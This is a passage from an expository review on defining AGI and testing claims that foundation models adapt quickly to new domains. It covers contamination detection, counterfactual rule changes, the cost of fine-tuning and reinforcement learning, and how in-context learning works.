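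LeCun's side also has a mathematical argument, based on the No Free Lunch theorem. In the version relevant here, every learner has the same average accuracy on unseen cases when all possible problems are weighted equally. Suppose a learner has seen the yes-or-no labels of every case but one. Half of the possible problems that fit those labels give "yes" for the last case and half give "no", so any guess is right half the time. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no system can be good at everything, and that a system that spreads finite resources over infinitely many tasks has almost nothing for each.

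The conclusion holds for all conceivable problems, but most of those are pure noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that a random string has at most about a 1 in 500,000 chance of having a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself. Real data are much more regular, and the regularities often recur across domains. Goldblum and colleagues converted tabular data, including airline delay records, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the networks still found patterns that carried over to new cases. The researchers concluded that one flexible learner with a preference for simple patterns can handle a wide range of real problems.

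The theorem is therefore a poor argument against a machine that could learn most things people care about. It is also a poor argument against Legg and Hutter's definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues call infeasible, because that definition gives more weight to simpler environments. This weighting is why a crude learner can beat Deep Blue on their measure. Machines can improve their scores even though a perfect score is impossible. Chollet makes a similar concession about the theorem, although he agrees with LeCun that human intelligence is specialized.

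Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is about whether to call human intelligence "general". LeCun expects machines eventually to match humans in every domain, and Hassabis accepts that finite systems specialize. Specifying a range of tasks and asking how quickly a foundation model learns across it is a more useful way to judge the model. For example, success in five office-software tasks supports a claim about office software, whether or not human intelligence is called general.

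### Dropping AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term "AGI" creates a false impression of agreement and makes vague experiments look like tests of something definite. They list at least eight things that machine learning researchers mean by "generality". A system may count as general, for example, because it does many set tasks, because developers could train it for any task, because it handles data unlike its training data, or because its performance surprises people.

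A paper on quick adaptation can demonstrate one kind of generality, such as learning from a prompt, and readers can take it as evidence of another, such as coping with data from an unfamiliar domain. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a related problem they call "generality debt," in which researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what they want it to do.

They also object to treating definitions such as universal intelligence as neutral, because someone has to choose which abilities are worth having, even if a mathematical weight hides the choice. They are sceptical of Chollet's puzzle tests too, because a prominent test can turn into a race for the top score. In place of AGI, they recommend several specific goals, a variety of approaches, and a bigger role for other disciplines and communities in choosing them.

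Their advice works well for designing research. An experiment can refute the claim "This model learns an unfamiliar card game to club standard in five games", but it can't refute "this model is a step toward AGI" until someone defines AGI. The advice is less useful to someone who has to respond to a company's announcement that AGI has arrived. That person can't avoid the term, but can ask the company to replace it with a specific claim and then test that claim.

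### How much the choice of definition matters

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones applied different kinds of definition to the claim that current generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He grouped the definitions by what they count as an achievement: task performance, economic substitution for workers, position in a scheme of capabilities, a psychological profile, or skill-acquisition efficiency. A sixth position rejects the idea of a yes-or-no verdict.

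The claim held under the task-performance definitions but not under the capability, psychological or skill-acquisition ones. It couldn't be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI had replaced workers. Aguilera Briones used sources from 2024 and 2025 and did all the scoring himself, so his verdicts don't settle anything about the models of late 2026. The result also follows partly from the wording of the claim, since outperforming people is already a matter of performance. It still illustrates that the same evidence can lead to a yes or a no, depending on the definition. For that reason, he also asks who wrote a definition, who profits from it, and who has the authority to change it or certify that a system meets it.

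Definitions based on learning can ignore forgetting. Chollet's formula assumes, for simplicity, that a system returns to its initial state before each new task, though he says others could extend it to lifelong learning. Some developers consider learning from experience essential to AGI. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still lack this ability.

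Imagine a model that can learn most unfamiliar tasks from a few examples, performs them as well as the median skilled adult, and loses each new skill when the session ends. The definitions treat it very differently:

| Definition | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Could reach Level 2, "Competent AGI". Forgetting carries no set penalty. |
| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not AGI. With nothing for long-term memory storage, it can score at most 90%. |
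| Ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Strong on learning but weak on memory, so it lacks human generality. |
| OpenAI's charter | AGI only if it outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Forgetting matters where it harms that work. |
| Nilsson's employment test | Credit for each job it can do acceptably. Jobs that depend on accumulated knowledge may be out of reach. |
| Profit threshold (OpenAI and Microsoft) | Depends on earnings. Neither learning nor forgetting counts directly. |
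| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Credit for the reward it earns. Forgetting costs reward within a long-running environment, but nothing between environments. |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | High score if it started with little relevant knowledge. Forgetting between tasks costs nothing. |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Good score for speed, but not SAI until it can learn to exceed people. No requirement to retain skills. |
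| No AGI goal (Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) | No verdict. Judge the learning and the forgetting against separate, specific goals. |

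## Checking whether the domain is new to the model

A domain that is new to a user may already be covered in the model's training data. A beekeeper who asks a chatbot about a sick hive may never have seen it discuss bees, but its training data probably included many beekeeping manuals. In that case, a good answer counts for less under Chollet's formula. Whatever the definition of AGI, the answer is also weak evidence of how well the model would do in a domain with no manuals.

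Novelty comes in degrees:

- **New test items.** The task is familiar, but the particular cases are not, as with another sum in ordinary arithmetic.
- **New combinations of known skills.** A model that can write sonnets and explain tax law has to write a sonnet about tax law.
- **A new surface on a known structure.** A familiar logic puzzle returns with different characters and a different setting.
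- **New rules.** The model has to add in base 9, or play chess with the knights and bishops in each other's places.

Whether a domain has a new rule or only a new surface depends on what the learner already understands. Base 9 arithmetic has a new rule for a child who has memorised sums in base 10, but someone who understands place value can apply a rule they already know.

### A bound on error in a new domain

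Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a predictor trained in one domain will work in another. One of their examples is a spam filter that learned from one group's email and now has to serve a new person. For predictors that give yes-or-no answers, they proved that:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- h is the predictor, here the filter.
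- ε_S(h) is its error rate in the old (source) domain, and ε_T(h) is its error rate in the new (target) domain.
- d(S, T) is a distance between the inputs in the two domains. To find half of it, take any two predictors of the same type and compare how often they disagree in each domain. Half the distance is the largest difference that any pair can show.
- λ is the lowest total error, old domain plus new, that any single predictor of that type can achieve.

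Suppose the filter misjudges 3% of the old email, half the distance is 0.10 and λ is 0.04. It will then misjudge at most 17% of the new person's email. If the new person has different ideas about what counts as spam, λ is large, so good results on the old email guarantee very little about results on the new email.

Researchers can estimate the distance without labels by training a classifier to tell which domain an example comes from. The distance is greater when the classifier can separate the domains more easily. The full bound also includes a term for sampling error, which grows as the predictors become more flexible.

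The bound is of little use for checking whether a domain is new to a model trained on much of the web. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have no sample of the old domain. For a model with billions of adjustable weights, the sampling term is also enormous unless the samples are enormous too. The distance can be large even when the training data include many examples from the new domain. If one document in 10,000 is about radiology, the training data as a whole look very unlike radiology, yet the model may have been trained on millions of radiology reports. And the bound is only an upper limit on a predictor's error, so a large distance doesn't mean that the predictor will fail.

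The bound separates unfamiliar inputs from conflicting rules. Sums in base 9 look much like sums in base 10, so the distance is small. But 5 + 6 is 12 in base 9 and 11 in base 10, so λ is large for any predictor that ignores the stated base.

In practice, testers rely on experiments, which can lead them to mistake real adaptation for contamination (a false alarm) or a familiar domain for a new one (a false pass).

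### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data, which is possible for a few open models such as Olmo 3. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all the data from Olmo 3's later training stages and 1% of its pretraining data for "semantic duplicates" of test questions, which are items that are worded differently but teach the same solution. Software picked out the closest matches in meaning, and another language model judged whether a selection of them were duplicates.

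Researchers found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from CodeForces. Developers' usual filters look mostly for matching text, and none of those tested removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

To measure the effect, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half and by just as much on the other half, but it barely changed on a related test, TrueDetective. They call this "shallow generalization" because the model improves on a test's unseen questions but not on similar tests. The evidence from TrueDetective is weak, since Olmo 3 was already close to guessing there before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on rewritten MBPP exercises also raised the model's score on a different programming test from 55% to 67%, which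 looks like ordinary learning.

Much smaller numbers of duplicates also raised scores. With four duplicates of each practised question per 10,000 training examples, three models scored about 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half of MuSR than after clean training.

A search of the training data can raise a false alarm by finding material that any decent course would include. For example, one MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Finding a similar function in the training data may show only that the model was trained on ordinary programming material. Searches probably make the opposite error more often, passing a domain as new when the model has already seen it. Spiesberger and colleagues searched only 1% of the pretraining data, and their judging model missed 30% of one class of CodeForces duplicates.

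### Comparing tasks from before and after the cutoff

When a model's training data are secret, testers can use dates, since the model can't have trained on a task released after its data collection ended. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, tried this with 12 models, including five from the GPT-3 series, on 16 classification tasks. They were concerned that the training data might include worked examples of a task, even if the test questions had not leaked. A model that has trained on such examples isn't really doing the task zero-shot or few-shot, even if its prompt contains few or no examples.

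One study compared language models with a baseline that always gave the most common answer. The models beat this baseline much more often on tasks released before their training data was collected than on later ones. The researchers also asked the models to produce training examples for each task. In 51 pairings of a model with a later task, the model produced no examples, and it beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of them.

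Task difficulty doesn't easily explain the difference, because fine-tuned models did about as well on the newer tasks as on the older ones. Weak models may explain part of it, though, since the open models in the study stayed near the baseline even on old tasks, so their failures on new tasks are unsurprising.

Later results are mixed. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.4% higher on competition problems from before its cutoff than on later ones, and that o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had smaller gaps in the same direction. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on items with sources from after their cutoff as on earlier ones, although GPT-5.4 had only three such later items. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover scientific findings, showed no consistent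 advantage for older findings among tasks of similar difficulty.

Some of this disagreement may come from how the test questions are written. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers. Eight models, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. When the researchers instead made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of such papers, three older models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower after the cutoff, and three newer ones scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower.

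Zhang and colleagues also took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier open model, and estimated which training documents most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the multi-step ones. A test can therefore give a false pass, showing no drop after the cutoff even when the model was trained on the sources. A false alarm, where scores drop for some other reason, typically happens because the newer tasks are harder.

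If a model answers questions based on a paper equally well whether or not it was trained on that paper, its success probably doesn't depend on having memorized it. This is good evidence that the model can handle new test items, but mathematics is still a familiar domain for it.

Some detectors look for signs of memorisation in a model's answers instead of using dates. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested ten of them and reported that reinforcement learning conceals contamination. Reasoning models are usually trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, so when such a detector finds no contamination, that is weak evidence that the domain is new to the model.

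### Changing the rules of a familiar task

Testers can also keep a task's basic procedure but change a rule. Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this for 11 tasks with GPT-4 and three other models in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it got 98% of two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 39% in base 9. It judged the legality of chess openings correctly 88% of the time with the normal setup and 54% with knights and bishops swapped, compared with 50% for guessing.

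The researchers used simpler questions to check whether the models had understood the new rules. GPT-4 was right 90% of the time when asked for the number after a given one in base 9, so misreading the instructions explains only a small part of the drop. Familiarity seems to explain more, since GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in base 9.

The result most relevant to the claim about quick adaptation came from adding worked examples to the prompt. With 16 examples, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose from 39% to 88%, compared with almost 100% in base 10. The model could adapt to the unfamiliar rule, but it needed more help than with the familiar one. Wu and colleagues say that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

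Reinforcement learning hasn't removed the problem in small models. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when the stated rules contradicted what it had learned, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. We can't infer from these results how the far larger models of late 2026 would do.

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) gives sample answers to the base-arithmetic prompt that Wu and colleagues designed. The problem is to add 66 and 50 in base 7. One response converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83, and converts 83 back to base 7 to get 146, which is correct. Another gives 116, the ordinary base-10 sum.

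Changing a task's rules can wrongly suggest that a model relied on similar training data if the change also makes the task harder in some irrelevant way. Other researchers had found that GPT-4 did badly on letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, and took this as evidence that its earlier success depended on such data. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, suspected that GPT-4 had trouble counting positions in the new alphabet. When they let it run code to find the positions, it did about as well as people.

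False passes happen when the "new" rule is also in the training data. For example, octal arithmetic is standard in computing, and the swapped chess position is a starting position in Chess960, an established variant.

### Counting how often concepts occur

A search for duplicates gives a yes or no answer, but exposure is a matter of degree. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish" and "brushing teeth", appeared in five sets of captioned images. It compared the counts with the performance of ten versions of CLIP, which matches images with text, and 24 models that generate images from text.

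For CLIP, accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

Each tenfold increase in examples adds the same b points. If going from 100 images of a bird to 1,000 adds eight points, the next eight points require 10,000 images. That many images are hard to find for a rare concept, and most of the concepts in these datasets were rare. The models had often seen many examples of the concepts during pretraining, so "zero-shot" in these tests meant only that the prompt contained no examples.

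Common concepts might also have more training images that closely resemble the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues used a model whose developers had started with 200 million training images and removed the 50 million most similar to the test images. The pattern remained, as it did with entirely synthetic data. But rare concepts may also be inherently harder to recognise. For example, telling two obscure warblers apart is harder than recognising a dog.

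A high count can make a new domain look familiar, since "chess" may appear millions of times in data that never mention a particular variant. The count can also be low for a familiar concept if the data use another name for it. The study was about image models, so its results may not apply to reasoning models, which can sometimes work out an unfamiliar concept from a description.

### Private tests and invented domains

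Testers can try to avoid contamination by keeping questions private, as with some sets of ARC-AGI puzzles. But a developer can still train a model on the same type of question, and the gains on MuSR's unseen half suggest that the model would then pass a private test even though the domain wasn't new to it.

Test questions can also leak into training data when people try them on a model. Li and Flanigan noticed that later GPT-3 models did suspiciously well on FOMC, a financial dataset released after those models' training data were collected. The dataset's creators had tried it on GPT-3 models before releasing it, and OpenAI may have used those queries for training.

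Other testers invent a domain or choose one that little has been written about, such as an esoteric programming language. For *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), Ghosh, Das and colleagues made up formal languages, whose sentences are strings of symbols that follow fixed rules. They gave 18 open models up to 1,024 sample strings, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. They then tested whether each model assigned higher probability to new valid strings than to strings with errors.

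Fine-tuning generally worked better when the test used the same language as the samples. When the test used a different language, the two methods did equally well, and the models handled only languages close to the one they had learned. Because nobody had published these strings, the result is good evidence of learning and of its limits in models with at most 13 billion parameters.

Tests on invented domains can also mislead. In-context learning in this experiment depended partly on which symbols the language used, so a model may score low more because the symbols are awkward than because it can't learn the rules. A model could also score well without learning a new structure. These grammars nest phrases inside phrases, as English does, so the model may only need to recognise a familiar structure in new symbols.

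### Why overlap isn't disqualifying

Defenders of foundation models can reply that people learn in much the same way. A violinist picks up the viola quickly because most of the technique carries over, but she has still learned it. Webb and colleagues point out that similarity is central to human reasoning, and suggest that in-context learning may itself be a form of analogy. People may also do worse under unfamiliar rules. Wu and colleagues expect that people could adapt with enough time, but they didn't test any people.

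This reply is right that a model can adapt to a domain that overlaps somewhat with its training data, since transfer requires some overlap. But the amount of overlap matters, because a violinist who seems to learn the viola quickly isn't adapting at all if she has secretly played it for ten years.

Both responses to the base-7 sum, for example, relied on familiar arithmetic. The one that converted the numbers to base 10 and back followed the new rule, but the one that gave 116 did not.

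## Counting what the adaptation cost

Even when a rule or domain really is new to a model, adapting to it may have taken a lot of resources. Developers often speak of "minimal fine-tuning", which can mean that the model needed few examples, that training adjusted few of its parameters, that it used little computation, or that people did little work. An adaptation can be small by one of these measures and large by another. In one experiment, a language model became much better at mathematics after training on a single problem, but it attempted that problem almost two million times.

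### Few trained numbers

A language model keeps most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning can adjust all of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original matrix W₀ and adds a correction, the product of two much thinner matrices:

W = W₀ + B × A

Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, for a total of about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, while A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 32,768 numbers, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4% of the original count. B starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before.

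B × A is the same size as W, so the correction can alter every entry of W, and it would be wrong to conclude that 99.6% of the weights stay the same. But the entries can't all vary independently, because each column of the correction is a mixture of the same eight columns.

The reductions also vary a lot depending on what is measured. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, a factor of 10,000, but running an adapted version still requires the 350-gigabyte original. Memory use during training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and training ran only about 25% faster because every example still has to pass through the whole model.

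Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how few trained numbers would be enough. Their method was:

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

Here θ₀ is the full list of pretrained weights, and z is a short list of d numbers, the only ones that training adjusts. P is a fixed random rule that turns z into a change to those weights. A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that gives a satisfactory result, which they define as 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gets 85%, for example, the target is 76.5%.

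RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights, needed only 207 numbers to reach the target on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. It needed 774 on a similar test with pairs of questions. In a smaller RoBERTa pretrained from scratch, the intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell as pretraining went on. Larger models generally had lower intrinsic dimensions too.

Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret intrinsic dimension as the length of the shortest description of a task, given the pretrained model. A short description can be enough if the recipient already knows a lot. The instruction "Play it as a waltz" changes every bar of a tune in five words, but only if the musician knows what a waltz is. A low intrinsic dimension therefore suggests that pretraining supplied most of what the task required, which means high priors in Chollet's formula.

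Adapting a model with only 200 numbers doesn't show that it took in little from the new data. At 32 bits each, those numbers hold 6,400 bits, enough in principle to record the yes-or-no label of every one of MRPC's about 3,700 training examples. The 90% target is also lenient, because the hardest part of a task may be in the remaining 10%.

### How much data pretraining saves

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the value of pretraining in units of data. They pretrained models on ordinary text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and compared them with models of the same size that had trained only on Python. When the fine-tuning data were scarce, the results roughly fitted this law:

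D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

- D_T is the data saved: how many more characters of Python the Python-only model would need to predict Python equally well.
- D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning.
- N is the number of weights, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and word positions.
- k, α and β are constants. For transfer from text to Python, they are 19,000, 0.18 and 0.38.

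For a pretrained model with 100 million weights, fine-tuned on a million characters of Python, the characters contribute a factor of about 12 (10⁶ to the power 0.18) and the weights a factor of about 1,100 (10⁸ to the power 0.38). Multiplying the two factors together and then by 19,000 gives about 250 million characters. Pretraining has made the million characters about as useful as 250 million would be without it.

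With ten times as much Python, the saving grows only to about 380 million characters, or 38 for each character supplied. With the original million characters and a model ten times larger, it grows to 600 million. The formula fits some results only loosely. For a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, it gives a saving of about 475 times the fine-tuning data, while the paper's chart shows about 1,000 times.

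The law measures how much data pretraining saved but leaves out how much pretraining used. The pretraining text came to 24 billion characters, roughly a hundred times the saving in the worked case. Pretraining can still be worthwhile, because the same pretrained model can serve many other tasks. It can also do harm. When Python data was plentiful, small pretrained models ended up worse than models trained only on Python, an effect Hernandez and colleagues called "ossification".

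Later work has made the law look less universal. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on five datasets and fitted a different formula:

loss = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

Loss is the model's prediction error, p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the error that no amount of either can remove. G, the "transfer gap", is what remains inside the brackets after unlimited pretraining, so only more fine-tuning data can reduce its effect. The gap ranged from 0.17 for recent mathematics papers to 2.57 for an encyclopedia of an invented world. It was only 0.55 for the genome of a house cat. This surprised Barnett, who suggested that the genome contains little structure for a model to learn.

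Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, tested the 2021 law on models trained on heart traces. Pretraining reduced the data needed for all six tasks, especially those closest to the pretraining task. But the reduction tended to be larger for smaller models, the reverse of the Python result. This may be because these models were pretrained on labelled traces instead of learning to predict text.

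More pretraining can also make a model harder to adapt. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights. After the same kind of fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Longer pretraining had made the weights more sensitive to any change. They didn't see this effect in a model with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

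### Training on one example

Fine-tuning often brings the largest gains early. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes prediction error falling quickly with the first examples and then levelling off. In an extreme case, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports training a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on one school-level problem about wind pressure on a sail. The model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0% to 74.0%. Training on 1,209 problems instead raised it to 75.2%.

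The number of examples is a poor measure of the computation used here. Each training step used 1,024 attempts at the problem, and the best result came after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million attempts. The researchers chose the problem by first training the model on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps and finding those on which its accuracy varied most. This search was largely unnecessary, because training on almost any problem the model could sometimes solve raised its score by about 30 points.

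The sail problem can't have taught the model much mathematics. Before training, the model gave 12.7 or 12.70, the correct value to one decimal place, in 57.8% of its attempts. The official answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers and trained the model only to vary its output more, it still reached 63.4% on MATH500.

Some of the gain came from fixing the format of answers. Before training, for example, the model once repeated a formatting word and never gave a final answer. The researchers report that training on the sail problem also produced clear gains beyond formatting. Another model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, improved only from 40.8% to 45.8% with the same problem, so the result depends heavily on what the model can already do.

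*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the finding to other subjects. Reinforcement learning on one carefully chosen mathematics problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. The training probably made the model better at using knowledge it already had, since one mathematics problem is unlikely to have taught it biology.

### Teaching a skill or bringing one out

Researchers disagree about whether this is true of reinforcement learning in general. Many of them test it with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, it will usually fail on the first try but has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries. If training then makes the model succeed on the first try, it has made the model more reliable at something it could already do.

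Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, reviews evidence on both sides. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did much better than their base models when given few tries, but that the base models often caught up when given many. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, describes a similar result, in which first-try accuracy rose about two points while the share of problems solved in 64 tries fell about three points.

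On the other side, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave models two separate skills and found that reinforcement learning could teach them to combine the two in ways they hadn't practised. Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models partway through pretraining and saw gains even when the models were allowed many attempts.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the token choices that explain why reinforcement learning had raised a small model's first-try score on 120 hard competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

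The untrained model wrote 96% of each solution, but this doesn't settle the matter in favour of eliciting, because a few decisions can determine everything that follows, as a wrong step early in a proof does. When the researchers made the untrained model favour its own most probable solutions, they didn't get the same gain. Training had added some good decisions that the model wouldn't reliably have made by itself, though it already had most of the skill needed to carry them out.

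Qu's own experiment shows when each side is likely to be right. It used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. In that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem that mixed them, even with 64 tries.

Reinforcement learning then did not improve two of the models, but it raised the first-try score of the third, Gemma-3-1B, from zero to 47.6%. Gemma improved because it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries each, according to the training logs, so there was something to reward. After 100 worked examples of mixed problems, all three models solved some test problems, and reinforcement learning improved all of them. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 6.4% to 45.2% on the first try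 and from 18.0% to 48.2% with 64 tries.

Qu concludes that we can't say whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities until we specify what the base model can already do. The experiment used toy tasks and models with under 2 billion weights, but the reasoning is sound, because a method that rewards success only works if the model sometimes succeeds. Reinforcement learning can then make a very rare combination of skills common, and it seems fair to call that learning.

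A practical check is to let the base model try the new task many times before any training. If it sometimes succeeds by a valid method, later training probably made an existing ability more reliable. If it never does, success after training is better evidence of a new skill. However, Gemma's test results show that a model that fails in all 64 tries may still be able to succeed with more.

### Whose work the adaptation was

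A count of examples, weights and computation leaves out the decisions people make. Kriuk estimates that a typical applied machine learning project involves at least fifty human decisions and sometimes several hundred, such as what learning rate to use, how to clean the data and when to stop training. People still have to choose a foundation model's prompts and settings, and Kriuk argues that the human role has moved rather than disappeared.

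Kriuk adds that building and running a leading model in 2026 takes far more people than a narrow model did in 2016. But this compares whole models, and a leading model serves far more tasks. If a thousand people build a model that adapts to a million tasks, the human work per task may be very small. The relevant measure for a claim about quick adaptation is the extra work each new task requires, and AI agents can now do some of that work.

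Much of this work goes into "skills", which *Skill-R1* (2026) defines as reusable procedures, such as written instructions or guidance on using tools, that stay outside the model's weights. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave agents a library of human-provided skills and traced the origin of each line in the robot-control programs the agents wrote. New code made up 24% of the lines for Claude Opus 5 at a very high effort setting, 18% for Opus 5.5 and 12% for Fable 5.1. For GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 and two other models, it made up 4% to 7%.

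By that measure, people had supplied at least three quarters of each program, which supports Kriuk. But the share of copied lines probably overstates the human contribution, because choosing and arranging existing code is also work. A human programmer who builds an application mostly from standard libraries still gets credit for it.

Agents can also write the skills. In *SkillCommit* (2026), skills written by GPT-5.4 raised a much smaller model's average accuracy on four tasks by 21 percentage points, and skills written by another model raised it by 26. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to write skills from documents or from experience, judging each edit by whether it helped another model do the task. These skills worked better than skills produced by prompting or by fixed, multi-step procedures.

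Both systems could check their skills against results. Agents without such feedback are much more limited. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) points out that an expert's skill is valuable largely because it contains knowledge the model lacks. An agent that rewrites the skill without feedback can't add more of that knowledge and may lose some. The human share is therefore likely to shrink fastest where a computer can check success, as in programming, and more slowly where the crucial knowledge is in an expert's head.

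Kriuk's objection is right about many current systems, but it describes how people use the models more than a fixed limit on them. A report of quick adaptation should state who wrote the instructions, tools and tests, and how much of that work was specific to the task. In the humanoid test, for example, the models wrote the notes but not the balance controller.

### Should pretraining count as experience?

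Pretraining is by far the largest input that a count of examples leaves out. Defenders of foundation models can reply that people don't start from nothing either. Evolution shaped the human brain over millions of years, and an adult who learns a new game in an hour has had a childhood of practice with rules, objects and other people. Hernandez and colleagues similarly point out that people need little direct experience of a task partly because they transfer what they learned elsewhere.

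The comparison is reasonable, but the amounts and the content differ. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over 80 years would read about 3.5 billion words. Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to Springer and colleagues, or thousands of times as much text. Pretraining data may also include a great deal about Python and tax law, which evolution can't have taught anyone. Childhood is a closer match for pretraining, and people count it when it's relevant.

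Chollet's formula always counts pretraining, either as priors or as experience. A company that only wants to use an existing model can ignore the cost of pretraining, just as an employer doesn't pay for a new hire's schooling. In a comparison between a model and a person, the earlier experience each had of the domain itself matters most.

Hernandez and colleagues showed one way to estimate that part. Without any fine-tuning, their larger text-trained models predicted Python as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of their text. To test whether the text already contained that much Python, the researchers added another 0.3%. If it had, the effective amount should have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold. The text must therefore have contained much less Python than the models' performance suggested, and most of their head start came from learning about other things.

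## Telling learning from recall when a model is given examples

The head start from pretraining also makes few-shot success hard to interpret. Suppose a user shows a model three film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", and it marks a fourth correctly. It may have learned the task from the three reviews. But if its training data contained thousands of marked reviews, it may only have used the examples to identify which existing skill to apply. Under Chollet's formula, the model would earn little credit in the second case because its priors are high.

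### How a prompt changes behaviour when the weights stay fixed

A language model with fixed weights applies the same calculation to every prompt, but the examples are part of the input, so different examples can lead to different answers. Attention layers connect a question to earlier examples. For each token, an attention layer computes a query, which works like a search term, and compares it with a key for each earlier token. It then adds up information from those tokens, giving more weight to the ones whose keys match best. The word "bank" therefore gets different internal numbers after "river" than after "savings".

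Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that putting examples in a prompt has the same effect as temporarily changing the model's weights. They studied the transformer block, a unit that most language models repeat many times, in which an attention layer feeds a small neural network. The block gives the same output whether it processes a question with its context or processes the question alone after a low-rank correction to the small network's weights. Low-rank adaptation makes a similar correction, but the one produced by context lasts only as long as the prompt.

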